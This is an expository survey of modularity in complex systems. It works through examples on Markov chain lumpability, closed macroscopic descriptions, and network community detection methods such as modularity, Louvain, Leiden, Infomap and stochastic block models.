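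This agrees with Simon's remark that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems. But the systems people study come from evolution, engineering and training, not from random draws. They do something, often according to a fairly simple rule. For example, an ordinary circuit that compares two five-digit binary numbers computes one of the minute fraction of ten-input functions that split into modules. The lowest digits of the two numbers form a module, the lowest two digits of each form a larger one, and so on.

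The counting argument therefore gives little reason to expect that a particular organism or machine lacks modules, but the reply to it doesn't show that the system has modules either. The majority function, for example, is simple and useful but does not split into modules.

Another reply is that an approximate split may be good enough. For example, majority has an approximate module that computes whether at least one of inputs 1 and 2 is 1. If the rest of the circuit returns 1 exactly when this bit and input 3 are both 1, the output is correct for seven of the eight settings. It is wrong only when inputs 1 and 2 are 1 and input 3 is 0. Whether this error matters depends on the observer's purpose and on how often that setting occurs.

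However, approximation does not help much with random functions. Suppose an observer accepts a one-bit split that gives the wrong output for up to 102 of the 1,024 settings of ten inputs, about 10 per cent. An extension of the counting argument shows that fewer than one in 500,000 functions have a split even this rough. So if real systems usually have modules, the main reason must be that they are far from random, rather than that observers tolerate errors.

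### Markov chains

Unlike a Boolean function, which returns an answer and stops, many systems keep moving from one state to another. A Markov chain is the simplest model of such a system with some randomness. At each step, the probability of moving to any state depends only on the present state.

Imagine a cat in a house with four rooms. The bedroom is upstairs at the front, with the kitchen below it. The study is upstairs at the back, with the living room below it. A separate staircase joins each upstairs room to the room below. Each minute, the cat stays where it is with probability 0.69, goes to the other room on the same floor with probability 0.30, and takes the stairs with probability 0.01.

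Someone who wants to predict only which floor the cat will be on can ignore which room it is in, because the probability that it changes floors in the next minute is 0.01 in every room. A Markov chain is lumpable for a given division of its states into blocks if, for any two blocks, every state in the first has the same total probability of moving to the second (*Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models*, 2026). The sequence of blocks is then also a Markov chain. In this example the blocks are the floors, so the new chain has two states, upstairs and downstairs.

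In the shorter chain, the probability that the cat is upstairs minus the probability that it is downstairs is multiplied by 1 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.98 each minute. This factor is an eigenvalue of the chain, a number by which each step multiplies one pattern of imbalance between states. The difference halves in about 34 minutes. If the cat starts upstairs, the probability that it is upstairs falls to about 0.75 after 34 minutes and gradually approaches 0.5.

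Lumpability doesn't require weak interactions between blocks. The same house is lumpable if we group the two front rooms and the two back rooms, because the cat moves between front and back with probability 0.30 from every room. The difference between the probabilities of finding the cat in the front and in the back is multiplied by 0.40 each minute, so only about 1 per cent of it remains after five minutes. The house is also lumpable if we group diagonally opposite rooms, such as the bedroom and living room. All three divisions yield exact two-state chains, although only the division into floors has weak links between its blocks. Lumpability is thus closer to the narrow-interface criterion than to the density criterion.

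As with modules, checking every division of the states soon becomes impossible. In *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains*, Jacobi and Görnerup (2007) give a better method, which is to look for patterns of imbalance that have the same value in every state of a block. The chain is lumpable if the number of these patterns, including the uniform pattern that every chain has, equals the number of blocks. In the house, the pattern for the eigenvalue 0.98 is +1 in both upstairs rooms and −1 in both downstairs rooms, so it divides the house by floor. The patterns for the other two eigenvalues below 1 give the other two divisions. Jacobi and Görnerup also point out that a chain can have more than one valid lumping, as the house does.

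### When lumping fails

Now suppose the cat leaves the upstairs floor with probability 0.1 per minute from the bedroom and 0.5 per minute from the study. The chain is no longer lumpable by floor, because someone who knows only that the cat is upstairs cannot tell which probability applies.

The floors no longer form a Markov chain either. Suppose the cat is equally likely to enter either upstairs room and never goes directly from one to the other. When it has just arrived upstairs, the probability that it comes down in the next minute is 0.30. If it is still upstairs after five minutes, it is probably in the bedroom, and the probability that it comes down in the next minute has fallen to 0.12. To predict whether the cat will come down, an observer who sees only the floors has to keep track of how long it has been upstairs.

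A bad grouping can even make the short description more complicated than the full one. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a chain with three states, two of which lead to identical predictions, so the best predictor of the full chain needs to distinguish only two cases. But if we group one of those two states with the third, the best predictor of the sequence of groups has to distinguish infinitely many cases, one for each possible length of stay in the larger group.

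In the house, treating the bedroom and study as separate blocks solves the problem, as long as the two downstairs rooms have the same probability of leading to the bedroom and the same probability of leading to the study. This leaves three states instead of four. Other chains have no lumping except the two useless ones, in which every state is its own block or all the states form a single block.

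Most chains are like this. For a chain with three states, a, b and c, Rosas and colleagues show that we can merge a and b exactly when the probability of moving from a to c equals that of moving from b to c. If we chose the chain's probabilities at random from a continuous range, these two would almost never be equal. *Utilizing Network Structure to Bound the Convergence Rate* (2018) comments that it takes luck to find a real chain that is lumpable, so it also considers chains in which the probabilities may differ by up to a small amount, ε.

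### The Simon–Ando result

Small differences between rooms on the same floor may do little harm. Suppose the probability of leaving the upper floor is 0.008 per minute from the bedroom and 0.012 from the study, while the cat still moves between those two rooms with probability 0.30. If it starts in the bedroom, its probability of going downstairs in the first minute is 0.008. If it stays upstairs for two minutes, the probability for the next minute is 0.0097, and it soon settles very close to 0.01. By then the starting room hardly matters, so a two-state chain with a crossing probability of 0.01 is an excellent approximation.

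Herbert Simon and the economist Albert Ando proved the general result behind this example. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) explains that a nearly decomposable system can be represented as a set of independent subsystems plus an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem. *Reduction of Markov Chains using a Value-of-Information-Based Approach* (2019) describes how the subsystems, like the rooms in Simon's building, each approach their own local equilibrium long before the whole system settles.

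The approximation works because each block settles internally before much can leave it. It fails for the cat that leaves the bedroom with probability 0.1 and the study with probability 0.5, because the cat often leaves the study within a minute or two and nothing evens out the difference between the upstairs rooms in the meantime. Weak links between blocks are not enough to make the approximation work. If a door between the bedroom and study were almost always shut, the upper floor would settle slowly, and an observer might do better to treat the two rooms as separate blocks.

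Courtois (1975) worked out in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* how the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strongest coupling between blocks and on the blocks' internal structure. *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* reports that numerical work supports the approximation when blocks settle much faster than the whole system. It also warns that standard formulas for the aggregate system can mislead when applied to the wrong kind of system.

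Exact lumping and the Simon–Ando approximation therefore depend on different properties. Lumping by front and back works in the original house because the probabilities are equal, even though the cat crosses often. In the later version the probabilities are unequal, but the approximation works because crossings are rare and the cat's position mixes quickly among the rooms on each floor. A system needs only one of these properties to have a short description that predicts its own future well.

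### Self-contained macroscopic descriptions

Rosas and colleagues extend these ideas to processes that need not be Markov chains. They begin with a detailed process and a coarser one that can be calculated from it, as the floor can be worked out from the room. They ask when the coarse process is self-contained, as a computer program is. To predict what a program will do when instructed to add two numbers, a programmer needs to know the two numbers but not the state of each transistor.

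They define three kinds of closure, or self-containment. A coarse process has informational closure if its own history predicts its future as well as the full detailed history does. In the original house, someone who recorded every room the cat visited can predict its future floors no better than someone who recorded only the floors.

The other two definitions use causal states, an idea from computational mechanics. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same predictions about the future. A coarse process has causal closure if grouping detailed histories by what they predict about its future gives the same groups as grouping its own histories in the same way. Anyone who can set the coarse variables then has as much control over the coarse process's future as is possible. This claim about control holds only if the detailed description includes everything relevant.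 Otherwise, causal closure concerns only prediction.

Computational closure means that each causal state of the coarse process is a group of causal states of the detailed process, so the coarse process carries out part of the detailed process's computation.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. If the coarse description depends only on the present detailed state, either one also implies computational closure, but the reverse is false. They illustrate this with a chain of four states. It moves from states 1 and 3 to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from states 2 and 4 to 3 or 4 with equal probability. Call states 1 and 2 "A" and states 3 and 4 "B". If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs is statistically identical to fair coin tosses. It has a single causal state, so it has computational closure. But someone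 who knows the present state can predict the next letter with certainty. A researcher who had only the letters could never discover, however much data they collected, that a more detailed description would improve their predictions.

The main result is that a process has informationally and causally closed levels if and only if its causal states are lumpable. If every state of a Markov chain leads to different predictions, the causal states are the chain's own states, so the test is the one we applied to the house.

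### Closed levels are not always modules

One of their case studies is a random walk on a network of several communities. All links inside communities have the same strength, and all links between communities share a lower strength. They show that the walker's present community is a closed description, meaning that one can predict its future communities without knowing which node it is at.

This apparent connection between modules in a network and self-contained descriptions depends on the equal strengths of the links. The same calculation would work even if the links between communities were the stronger ones. In a real network, a node at the edge of a community usually has more outside links than a node in the middle, so a walker's probability of leaving depends on which node it is at. This makes the communities like the upper floor with unequal rooms. They may be approximately closed if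 the walker moves around inside each one long enough before leaving, but dense links alone do not make them exactly closed.

A closed description can also exist without any modules. Rosas and colleagues discuss the Ehrenfest model, in which gas molecules move between two connected chambers. At each step, one randomly chosen molecule may move to the other chamber. The number of molecules in the left chamber is a closed description, because its probability of rising or falling depends only on how many molecules are there, not on which ones. The molecules are all alike and do not interact, so nothing distinguishes any group of them as a module.

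Ashenhurst's test groups the elements of a system, whereas lumpability groups the states of the whole system. The review *Emergence* (2025) likens strong lumpability to modularity, but the Ehrenfest model shows that the resemblance is limited. Someone who finds no modules among a system's elements may still find a short description of the whole whose future can be predicted from its present state without further detail.

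### Symmetry as a source of closed levels

Closed descriptions are very rare among arbitrary processes. In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) proposes symmetry as one source of them. If swapping certain states leaves all the transition probabilities of a Markov chain unchanged, treating the swapped states as the same gives a closed description.

The original house illustrates this. Swapping front and back changes none of the probabilities, so we can treat the bedroom and study as one state and the kitchen and living room as another, which divides the house into floors. Swapping upstairs and downstairs divides it into front and back. Making both swaps at once gives the diagonal pairs. Allowing all of these swaps merges the whole house into one block. A chain with many symmetries can therefore have a hierarchy of closed descriptions.

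Symmetry is sufficient but not necessary for a closed description. If the cat moves from the bedroom to the study with probability 0.20 instead of 0.30, swapping front and back changes the probabilities. But the cat still changes floors with probability 0.01 from every room, so the floors remain a closed description.

A coarse description can require far less computation. Suppose an observer of the Ehrenfest model receives noisy measurements of the molecules and tracks the probability of every possible state. With 40 molecules, Rosas estimates that a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about fourteen days to update these probabilities once. With 50 molecules, it would need about forty thousand years. If the observer tracks only the number of molecules in one chamber, the same update takes a few femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁵ seconds each). However, the coarse estimate can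 be less accurate than the best estimate from all the measurements.

Rosas also tests the idea on Hopfield networks, simple neural networks that store patterns and settle into one of them from a given starting state. Each network had 400 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Coarse descriptions that followed from these symmetries, such as one that records the letter but not its orientation, predicted their own state 250 steps later substantially better than random coarse descriptions of the same size. This supports the theory, although random descriptions are easy to beat. As in the Ehrenfest model, the closed descriptions do not correspond to groups of neurons, because the similarity between the network's state and a stored letter depends on every neuron.

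### Is closure enough?

The description "the cat is somewhere in the house" is perfectly closed but useless. Rosas and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that a component of pure noise is closed because nothing predicts it, and that two copies of one process would count as two closed levels. They therefore compare the causal states of closed descriptions instead of the descriptions themselves. Pure noise then falls into the same class as a description that never changes, and the two copies count as one.

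*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) argues that closure does not show that a coarse level adds anything to how a system works beyond what the detailed level contributes. It gives an example of a coarse description that is completely consistent with the detailed one but adds nothing by the paper's measure of causation. This is a serious objection to defining emergence as closure. It matters less to someone who only wants a short description that predicts well, since such a description is useful even if it has no causal powers of its own.

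Closed levels are rare among arbitrary processes, but there may also be a reason to expect them in living things. Rosas and colleagues point out that an organism can warm a glass of water far more easily than it can change the momentum of one molecule in it. If coarse variables such as temperature are closed, an organism can control them without controlling the details, so organisms that depend on closed variables would survive better. The argument is plausible, but it applies only to closed levels that an organism can use, which may not be the levels a biologist wants to explain.

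Rosas and colleagues admit that their theory is difficult to apply to data from large systems, mainly because researchers would have to estimate a potentially huge number of causal states. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) allows approximate as well as exact closure, but an approximate test still needs information about how the system changes over time. Twenty elements that can each be on or off have about a million joint states, so a full table of transition probabilities between those states has about a trillion entries, while a list of which pairs of elements are connected has at most 190.

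## How are modules found from a network's connections?

Researchers seldom have a truth table or a full set of transition probabilities for a large system. Often they have only a network, a list of elements (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). They can still search it for structural modules, which network scientists call communities.

Most methods combine a score for how good a division is with an algorithm that searches for a division with a good score. The two are easy to confuse. *Flow-based Community Detection in Hypergraphs* (2021) describes Louvain and Leiden as algorithms used with the modularity score, and Infomap as an algorithm for a different score, the map equation.

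### The modularity score

Newman and Girvan introduced the modularity score in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* (2004). Their algorithm cut a network into smaller and smaller pieces by repeatedly removing the edge that lay on the most shortest paths between nodes, and they needed a way to decide which stage of the cutting was best. The share of edges inside groups is no use alone, because putting every node in one group gives 100 per cent. They therefore subtracted the share that would fall inside the groups by chance:

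Q = sum over all groups of [ l/m − (d/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of edges in the network and l is the number inside the group. A node's degree is its number of edges, and d is the total degree of the nodes in the group. The first term is the share of the network's edges that lie inside the group. The second term, (d/2m)², is about the probability that an edge would have both ends in the group if all the ends were joined at random, since the m edges have 2m ends and d of them are in the group.

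Suppose nodes A, B and C form a triangle, nodes D, E and F form another, and one edge joins C to D. The network has seven edges. Each triangle has three edges inside it and a total degree of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 5/28 to Q. The two triangles give Q = 5/14, or about 0.36.

If all six nodes are in one group, Q = 7/7 − (14/14)² = 0. A bad division can have a negative Q. Swapping C and D gives the groups A, B, D and C, E, F. Each has only one internal edge but a total degree of 7, so Q = 2 × (1/7 − 1/4), or about −0.21.

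The score cannot exceed 1, and Newman and Girvan report that networks with strong community structure typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Random networks can also score highly, so a high score does not prove that the groups are real.

The highest-scoring division may also not be the one an observer wants. Newman and Girvan tested their method on friendships among 34 members of a university karate club, which later split in two over a dispute about fees. One version of their algorithm put every member in the correct faction, and this division scored about 0.4, but a division into four groups scored higher. The four groups may well be real circles of friends, but someone predicting the split would need the division into two.

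### Louvain, step by step

Finding the division with the highest Q is NP-hard, so researchers use heuristics. One of the most popular is the Louvain method, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*. It starts with every node in its own group. For each node in turn, it calculates how much Q would rise if the node joined each neighbouring group. The node moves to the group with the largest gain, or stays where it is if no move would raise Q. The algorithm repeats this process over all the nodes until no single move raises Q.

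The gain in Q is quick to calculate. When a node on its own joins a group, Q changes by the number of edges between them divided by m, minus the product of the node's degree and the group's total degree divided by 2m². For the two triangles, m is 7, so we can multiply the change by 98 to get whole numbers. Each edge between the node and the group then adds 14, and we subtract the product of the degrees.

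- A would gain 14 − 2 × 2 = 10 by joining B and 14 − 2 × 3 = 8 by joining C, so it joins B. B has no reason to move.
- C has two edges to the group A, B, so it would gain 28 − 3 × 4 = 16 there, against 14 − 3 × 3 = 5 with D. It completes the first triangle.
- D would lose 7 by joining that triangle. It would gain 8 with either E or F, and we can suppose it joins E.
- E then does better with F (10) than with D (8), so it leaves D alone again. F stays with E.
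- On the next round, D gains 16 by joining E and F, which completes the second triangle.

Next, the algorithm shrinks each group to a single node. Edges between two groups become one edge weighted by the number of edges it replaces, and edges inside a group become a loop. The algorithm then repeats the procedure on the smaller network. In our example, merging the triangles would change Q by (14 − 7 × 7)/98 = −5/14, so the algorithm stops.

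Louvain can handle very large networks. Blondel and colleagues used it to divide a network of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes. They also tried it on phone calls between 2.6 million customers of a Belgian mobile phone company. In all but one of the 36 groups with more than 10,000 customers, over 85 per cent of members spoke the same language. The algorithm had no information about language, so this is good evidence that the groups correspond to something outside the network. It was a fairly easy test, though, because Belgian society is so strongly split between French and Dutch speakers.

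The same procedure works with other scores, and Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) survey them in a follow-up with the same main title.

### What Leiden repaired

In *From Louvain to Leiden* (2018), Traag, Waltman and van Eck show that Louvain can produce a group whose parts are not connected to each other. For example, in a group of seven nodes, node 0 may be the only link between nodes 1 to 3 and nodes 4 to 6. As other groups form, moving node 0 into one of them may raise Q. The other six nodes are then in two separate pieces, but each may still have its strongest edges to nodes in its own piece, so moving any one of them alone would not raise Q. Moving all three nodes of one piece out together would raise Q, but Louvain moves only one node at a time. It then shrinks the whole group to a single node and can no longer separate the pieces.

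This happens often in practice. Traag and colleagues ran Louvain on six real networks and counted a group as badly connected if their own algorithm could raise Q by splitting it. In a network of Amazon products, up to 25 per cent of groups were badly connected. In DBLP, a network of computer science co-authors, 16 per cent of groups were disconnected after repeated runs. Starting a new run from the previous result raised Q but made the problem worse, because it moved more of the nodes that held groups together.

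Their Leiden algorithm adds a step before shrinking the network. Within each group, it starts again from single nodes and merges them into subgroups, but only where they are well enough connected. It then shrinks each subgroup, rather than each whole group, to a single node, so a later round can still move one subgroup without the others. Traag and colleagues prove that every group is connected after each run. If the algorithm runs repeatedly, it eventually reaches a division in which moving any part of a group elsewhere would not raise the score.

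Leiden is also faster than Louvain, because after the first round it revisits only nodes whose neighbours have moved. On the hardest artificial network of ten million nodes, Louvain's first run took almost two and a half days and Leiden's took less than ten minutes. But Leiden still searches for the division with the highest Q, so if that division describes the network poorly, a better search only brings the result closer to it.

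### Infomap

Infomap uses the economy criterion instead of density. Rosvall and Bergstrom (2007) compare modules to cities in *Maps of random walks on complex networks reveal community structure*. Many American cities have a Main Street, and this rarely causes confusion because most journeys stay within one city. Reusing street names keeps them short, but a description of a journey must then name the city whenever the traveller enters a new one.

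Infomap tries to record the path of a random walker, which follows a randomly chosen edge from each node, in as few bits as possible. Each module has its own list of short codes for its nodes, plus a code for leaving the module. A separate list has codes for the modules themselves. In Rosvall and Bergstrom's example, recording a 71-step walk on a 25-node network takes 314 bits when every node has a unique code, with shorter codes for nodes that the walker visits more often. It takes 243 bits when the network is divided into four modules that reuse the same codes for different nodes.

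The map equation gives the average number of bits per step for any division:

L = q × H₀ + sum over all modules of pᵢ × Hᵢ

Here q is the share of steps on which the walker changes module, and H₀ is the average number of bits needed to name the module it enters. For module i, pᵢ is the rate at which the walker visits nodes in the module or leaves the module, and Hᵢ is the average number of bits needed to record each of these events. H₀ and Hᵢ are theoretical minimums, so L can be calculated without constructing the codes. The best division has the lowest L.

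For the two triangles, a single list of codes needs 2.56 bits per step. With one list per triangle, recording the nodes and exits takes 2.18 bits per step. The walker crosses the joining edge once every seven steps on average, and recording which triangle it enters takes one bit, which adds 0.14 bits per step. The total is 2.32 bits, so the division into triangles is best here too. Dividing a network into more modules shortens the codes for nodes but makes the walker change modules more often, and the best division balances these two effects.

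In *The map equation*, Rosvall, Axelsson and Bergstrom (2009) search for that division with a method that resembles Louvain but can also break up modules that merged too early.

### When the two scores disagree

The modularity score counts edges, whereas the map equation depends on where a walker can go. The difference matters most in networks with directed edges. Rosvall and colleagues give an example with sixteen nodes in four groups of four. In one version, a walker can circulate inside a group for a long time, and both scores favour the four groups. They then reverse two edges in each group, so that every node has only outgoing or only incoming edges. Each group still has the same number of internal edges and the same totals of incoming and outgoing edges, so Q for the four groups is still 0.55.

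But now a walker can take only one step before it gets stuck and the method has to move it to a random node. The walker no longer stays in any group for long. Describing the walk takes 4.58 bits per step with four modules and 3.93 with one, so the best description under the map equation keeps all the nodes in one module.

Both answers are valid. If the edges show money moving between banks, the map equation is the better choice for finding out where the money will go next. If the edges show which people admire which others, nothing moves along them, and the four groups may still be interesting. Rosvall and Bergstrom give much the same advice.

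Infomap tends to split long chains and grids into separate modules, as Kawamoto and Rosvall (2014) note in *Estimating the resolution limit of the map equation in community detection*. A random walker takes a long time to get from one end of a chain to the other, so giving each stretch its own codes saves bits even though the chain has no natural breaks.

### The resolution limit

The best-known problem with the modularity score is that it can hide small modules, however obvious they are. Fortunato and Barthélemy demonstrated this in *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007). A clique is a group of nodes in which every pair shares an edge. Suppose a network is a ring of 30 five-node cliques, with a single edge between each clique and the next. Each clique has ten internal edges, so the network has 330 edges in total. Anyone looking at a drawing of it would see 30 modules.

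With one group per clique, Q is about 0.876. Merging neighbouring cliques into 15 pairs raises Q to about 0.888. An algorithm that finds the highest Q will therefore miss the obvious modules.

Merging two neighboring cliques raises the score. The edge between them becomes internal, which adds 1/330, or about 0.0030, to the share of edges inside modules. The expected share, which is subtracted, rises by only 2 × (22/660)², or about 0.0022. The first increase is larger because, in a network this big, chance would produce fewer than one edge between two groups this small.

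For a ring of n cliques with k nodes each, grouping neighboring cliques in pairs gives a higher modularity score than treating each clique as its own module when n > k(k − 1) + 2. For five-node cliques, the threshold is 22, so single cliques score higher in a ring of 20, but pairs score higher in a ring of 30. Whether two cliques count as separate modules therefore depends on how many other cliques are in the ring, even if nothing inside the two changes.

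Suppose two groups each have total degree d and a single edge joins them. Merging them raises the modularity Q if d is less than √(2m), where m is the number of edges in the network. In a network with a million edges, this limit is about 1,414. For example, each group might be 38 people who all know one another, with one friendship between the two groups and one from each group to the rest of the network. Each group then has a total degree of 1,408, so merging them would raise Q. If more edges join the groups, merging them can raise Q even when they are much larger.

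Fortunato and Barthélemy also looked for hidden modules in real networks. In the 688-node yeast network that Rivelli also discusses, the highest-scoring division they found had nine modules, but dividing each of these separately gave 57 in total. For the 306 nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans*, four modules became 15. The smaller modules had more internal edges than expected by chance in the network as a whole, so they count as modules under the definition used for Q, yet the divisions into smaller modules had lower total scores. Maximising Q can therefore miss groups that meet this definition. The smaller modules may not be the right ones, however, since an algorithm that maximises Q can also divide a random group.

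### Adjusting the resolution

One proposed repair is to multiply the expected share by a number γ, the resolution parameter, which Reichardt and Bornholdt introduced in *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection*. The score for each group becomes l/m − γ(d/2m)². Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary modularity score, and a higher value penalizes large groups more heavily. In the ring of 30 cliques, any γ from about 1.4 up to the much higher value at which the cliques break up correctly makes each clique its own group.

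Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011) object in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* that raising γ enough to separate small modules can split large ones. Even a group whose internal edges are random can be cut in two so that fewer edges cross the cut than in an arbitrary division, and if γ is high enough, this cut raises the score. Their example has two 13-node cliques and one random group whose nodes have about 100 edges each, with single edges joining the three. Once the random group has more than about 230 nodes, no value of γ both keeps it whole and separates the cliques. Xiang and Hu (2011) reach a similar conclusion in *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection* and find that the problem does not depend on the size of the whole network.

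Lancichinetti and Fortunato then tested artificial networks of 10,000 nodes with modules of between 10 and 1,000 nodes. Although the modules were well separated, splitting and merging put at least 10 per cent of nodes in the wrong groups at every value of γ. Infomap found the correct division in the same kind of network. But when the modules were similar in size, the adjustable scores could do better than Infomap. Adjusting γ therefore works if a network's modules are roughly the same size and the researcher knows which value to choose. Lancichinetti and Fortunato could choose the best value because they already knew the correct division.

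The objection also weakens Fortunato and Barthélemy's advice to look inside each module for smaller ones. Doing so would be enough if the method only merged modules by mistake, but if it also splits them, a researcher has to work out which fragments to join back together.

The Constant Potts Model, another repair, removes the comparison with the whole network. It scores each group by its internal edges minus γ times its number of pairs of nodes. Merging two neighbouring five-node cliques adds one internal edge and 25 pairs, so it raises the score only if γ is below 1/25, however long the ring is. The model's inventors proved that it is "resolution-limit-free" under their own definition, but *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) points out that this definition is too easy to meet, since a method that puts every connected network in one group, and so never finds the cliques, also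 meets it. In Lancichinetti and Fortunato's tests, the Constant Potts Model also failed when module sizes varied widely.

### Modules at several levels

Part of the trouble comes from looking for a single division of a system that has modules inside modules. Kawamoto and Rosvall give the example of the world's roads, which form neighbourhoods, cities and continents. A method that returns a single level can show only one of these, and which one may depend on how much of the map is included. Infomap had this problem when Rosvall and Bergstrom used it to map citations among 6,128 journals. The social sciences formed 10 modules in the full map, but 54 when the social science journals were mapped alone.

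Louvain produces several levels of division because each round merges groups from the previous one. On the ring of 30 cliques, Blondel and colleagues found that the first round identifies the individual cliques and the second merges them into pairs, so the correct modules appear in the output but not in the final division. *Community detection in networks* (2016) reports that on artificial networks the lowest level matches the known modules far better than the top level, even though it has a lower Q. But these levels are by-products of the search, and an observer who doesn't already know the correct modules has to choose which level to use.

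*Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) presents a method that divides the network and then divides each part again. On a ring of 24 five-node cliques, the first division grouped several cliques together, but the second separated all of them in each of three runs.

Rosvall and Bergstrom extended the map equation to several levels in *Multilevel compression of random walks on networks reveals hierarchical organization* (2010). Modules can then contain smaller modules, as a country contains cities and a city contains streets. The method adds a level only if it shortens the description of the random walk, so the number of levels does not have to be set in advance and can differ between branches.

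Even the two-level map equation has a much weaker resolution limit than the modularity score, because its limit depends on the number of edges between modules rather than the total number of edges. By Kawamoto and Rosvall's approximate formula, a ring would need about 95,000 five-node cliques before merging neighbouring cliques shortened the description, whereas the modularity score favours merging them at just over 22. If more levels are allowed, the cliques stay separate in a ring of any size, because the extra levels can group neighbouring cliques without merging them. The two-level limit still applies if a network has no larger groupings.

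The number of levels varies widely between systems. Rosvall and Bergstrom found shallow hierarchies in networks with connections that span the whole system, such as neural networks, and deep ones in networks with well-separated regions, such as roads.

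## How can real modules be told from chance patterns?

A program that looks for the division with the highest modularity score always returns one, even if the network's edges were placed at random. A researcher needs to know how high a score chance alone can produce before treating the groups as meaningful.

### High scores in random networks

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied networks in which every pair of nodes has the same probability p of sharing an edge. No group of nodes in such a network has any tendency to stick together, but the best division often has a high modularity score Q all the same. For a network of S nodes, they estimate this score as

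Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/pS)^(2/3)

Here pS is roughly the mean degree. The formula is an estimate rather than a theorem, because it was chosen as the simplest one that fits two special cases. It agreed well with computer searches.

One published example is a random network of 200 nodes in which any two nodes are linked with probability p = 0.02, which gives about 400 edges. Dividing the nodes at random into seven equal groups leaves about 8 edges inside each group, but a search for the best division typically finds about 36. The seven groups then contain 252 of the 400 edges, or 63 per cent, against an expected 14 per cent, so the modularity Q is about 0.49. The formula for random networks gives 0.54. Both values are well inside the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Newman and Girvan reported for networks with strong community structure.

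The scores are high because 200 nodes can be divided into seven roughly equal groups in more than 10¹⁵⁰ ways. Almost all of these divisions have about 8 internal edges per group, but a few have far more, and the search finds one of those. The modularity score subtracts the number of internal edges expected in a division fixed in advance, which is much smaller than the number that chance produces in the best of 10¹⁵⁰ divisions. Peixoto (2021), in *Descriptive vs. inferential community detection in networks*, compares this to data dredging, in which a scientist tries many hypotheses on the same data and reports only those that look significant.

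He also maximised Q on 263 real networks and on shuffled versions with the same degrees. Networks that yielded many groups also tended to yield many after shuffling, even though shuffling had destroyed any communities.

### Comparison with a randomised network

Guimerà and colleagues recommend comparing a network's modularity score with the scores of random networks. A common way to make a random network is to pick two edges of the real one, such as A–B and C–D, replace them with A–D and C–B, and repeat this many times. This keeps every node's degree the same but removes the rest of the pattern. The researcher then searches the shuffled network for modules in the same way as the original. For example, *Modularity in Protein Complex and Drug Interactions Reveals New Polypharmacological Properties* reports a score of 0.78 for a network of 657 drugs connected by shared protein targets, against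 about 0.15 after shuffling.

A gap this large is good evidence that the network is not random, but much weaker evidence for the particular groups that the search found. Peixoto took a random network and added a few edges so that six of its nodes formed a clique. The best score was high enough to rule out a purely random network with good confidence (P = 0.002). But the best-scoring division had eight groups. One roughly matched the clique, and the other seven were chance patterns.

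A network can also score higher than its shuffled versions without having any natural breaks. Suppose 200 people sit in a circle and each knows the two nearest people on either side. This network has 400 edges, like the random example. If we cut the circle into ten arcs of 20 people, 30 edges cross between arcs, so Q is 0.925 − 0.1, or about 0.83. A random network of this size scores about 0.5. But moving every boundary along by one seat gives a different division with the same score.

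*A Big World Inside Small-World Networks* points out that modules may be a by-product of how a network grew, for example through gene duplication, rather than something evolution favoured. A high score does not show which of these explanations is correct.

Groups on which many runs of the search agree can still be chance patterns, although researchers sometimes trust such agreement. Peixoto combined 100,000 high-scoring divisions of one small random network and found substantial agreement among them. Any particular random network has some accidentally dense patches, and repeated runs can find the same ones. Drawings of networks can mislead in the same way, because the usual layout programs pull connected nodes together and make accidental patches look like clusters.

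### The stochastic block model

Another approach is to model how the network could have been produced. In the stochastic block model, every node belongs to one of q groups, and the probability of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups. The researcher sees only the edges and infers the groups that most plausibly led to them. The groups need not have many internal edges, so a network of trades between buyers and sellers can be divided into those two groups.

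The result depends on which version of the model is used. In *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks*, Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011) fitted the basic version with two groups to the karate club. The most likely division separated members with many friends from members with few, and the division into the two factions was the second most likely. In *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) report that a version that allows members of the same group to have different numbers of friends gives a division closer to the factions.

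The researcher also has to choose the number of groups. Fit alone is a poor guide, because adding groups lets the model match the network more closely, including its chance patterns. One solution is to choose the division that gives the shortest complete description of the network. Peixoto explains this description as a two-part message, which first describes the model, including each node's group, and then the edges, given the model. Adding groups makes the first part longer and the second part shorter.

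Suppose a network has 20 nodes in two halves of ten, with 30 edges inside each half and 5 between them. In a simple code with one group, the sender needs 8 bits to state the number of edges and 172 bits to specify which of the 190 pairs of nodes they join, for a total of 180. With two groups, the sender needs 20 bits for the nodes' labels, 18 for the numbers of edges inside and between the halves, and 103 to specify which pairs are joined. The total is 141 bits, so the description with two groups is shorter.

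Now suppose the 65 edges were placed at random, and a search found two halves with only 20 edges between them. The message with two groups would take about 190 bits, compared with 180 for the message with one group, even though the division looks good. The two-group message is longer because it includes 20 bits of labels, enough to pick out one of about a million possible labellings. Unlike the modularity score, the message length therefore accounts for the search through those labellings.

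The same measure can compare different kinds of models. Peixoto applied several to a network of protein interactions in the wild turkey. Describing the network took about 110,000 bits with a model in which edges are random apart from the nodes' degrees, 58,000 with a block model, and 49,000 with a block model that also allowed for extra triangles. The comparison can be useful even if none of these models is literally true.

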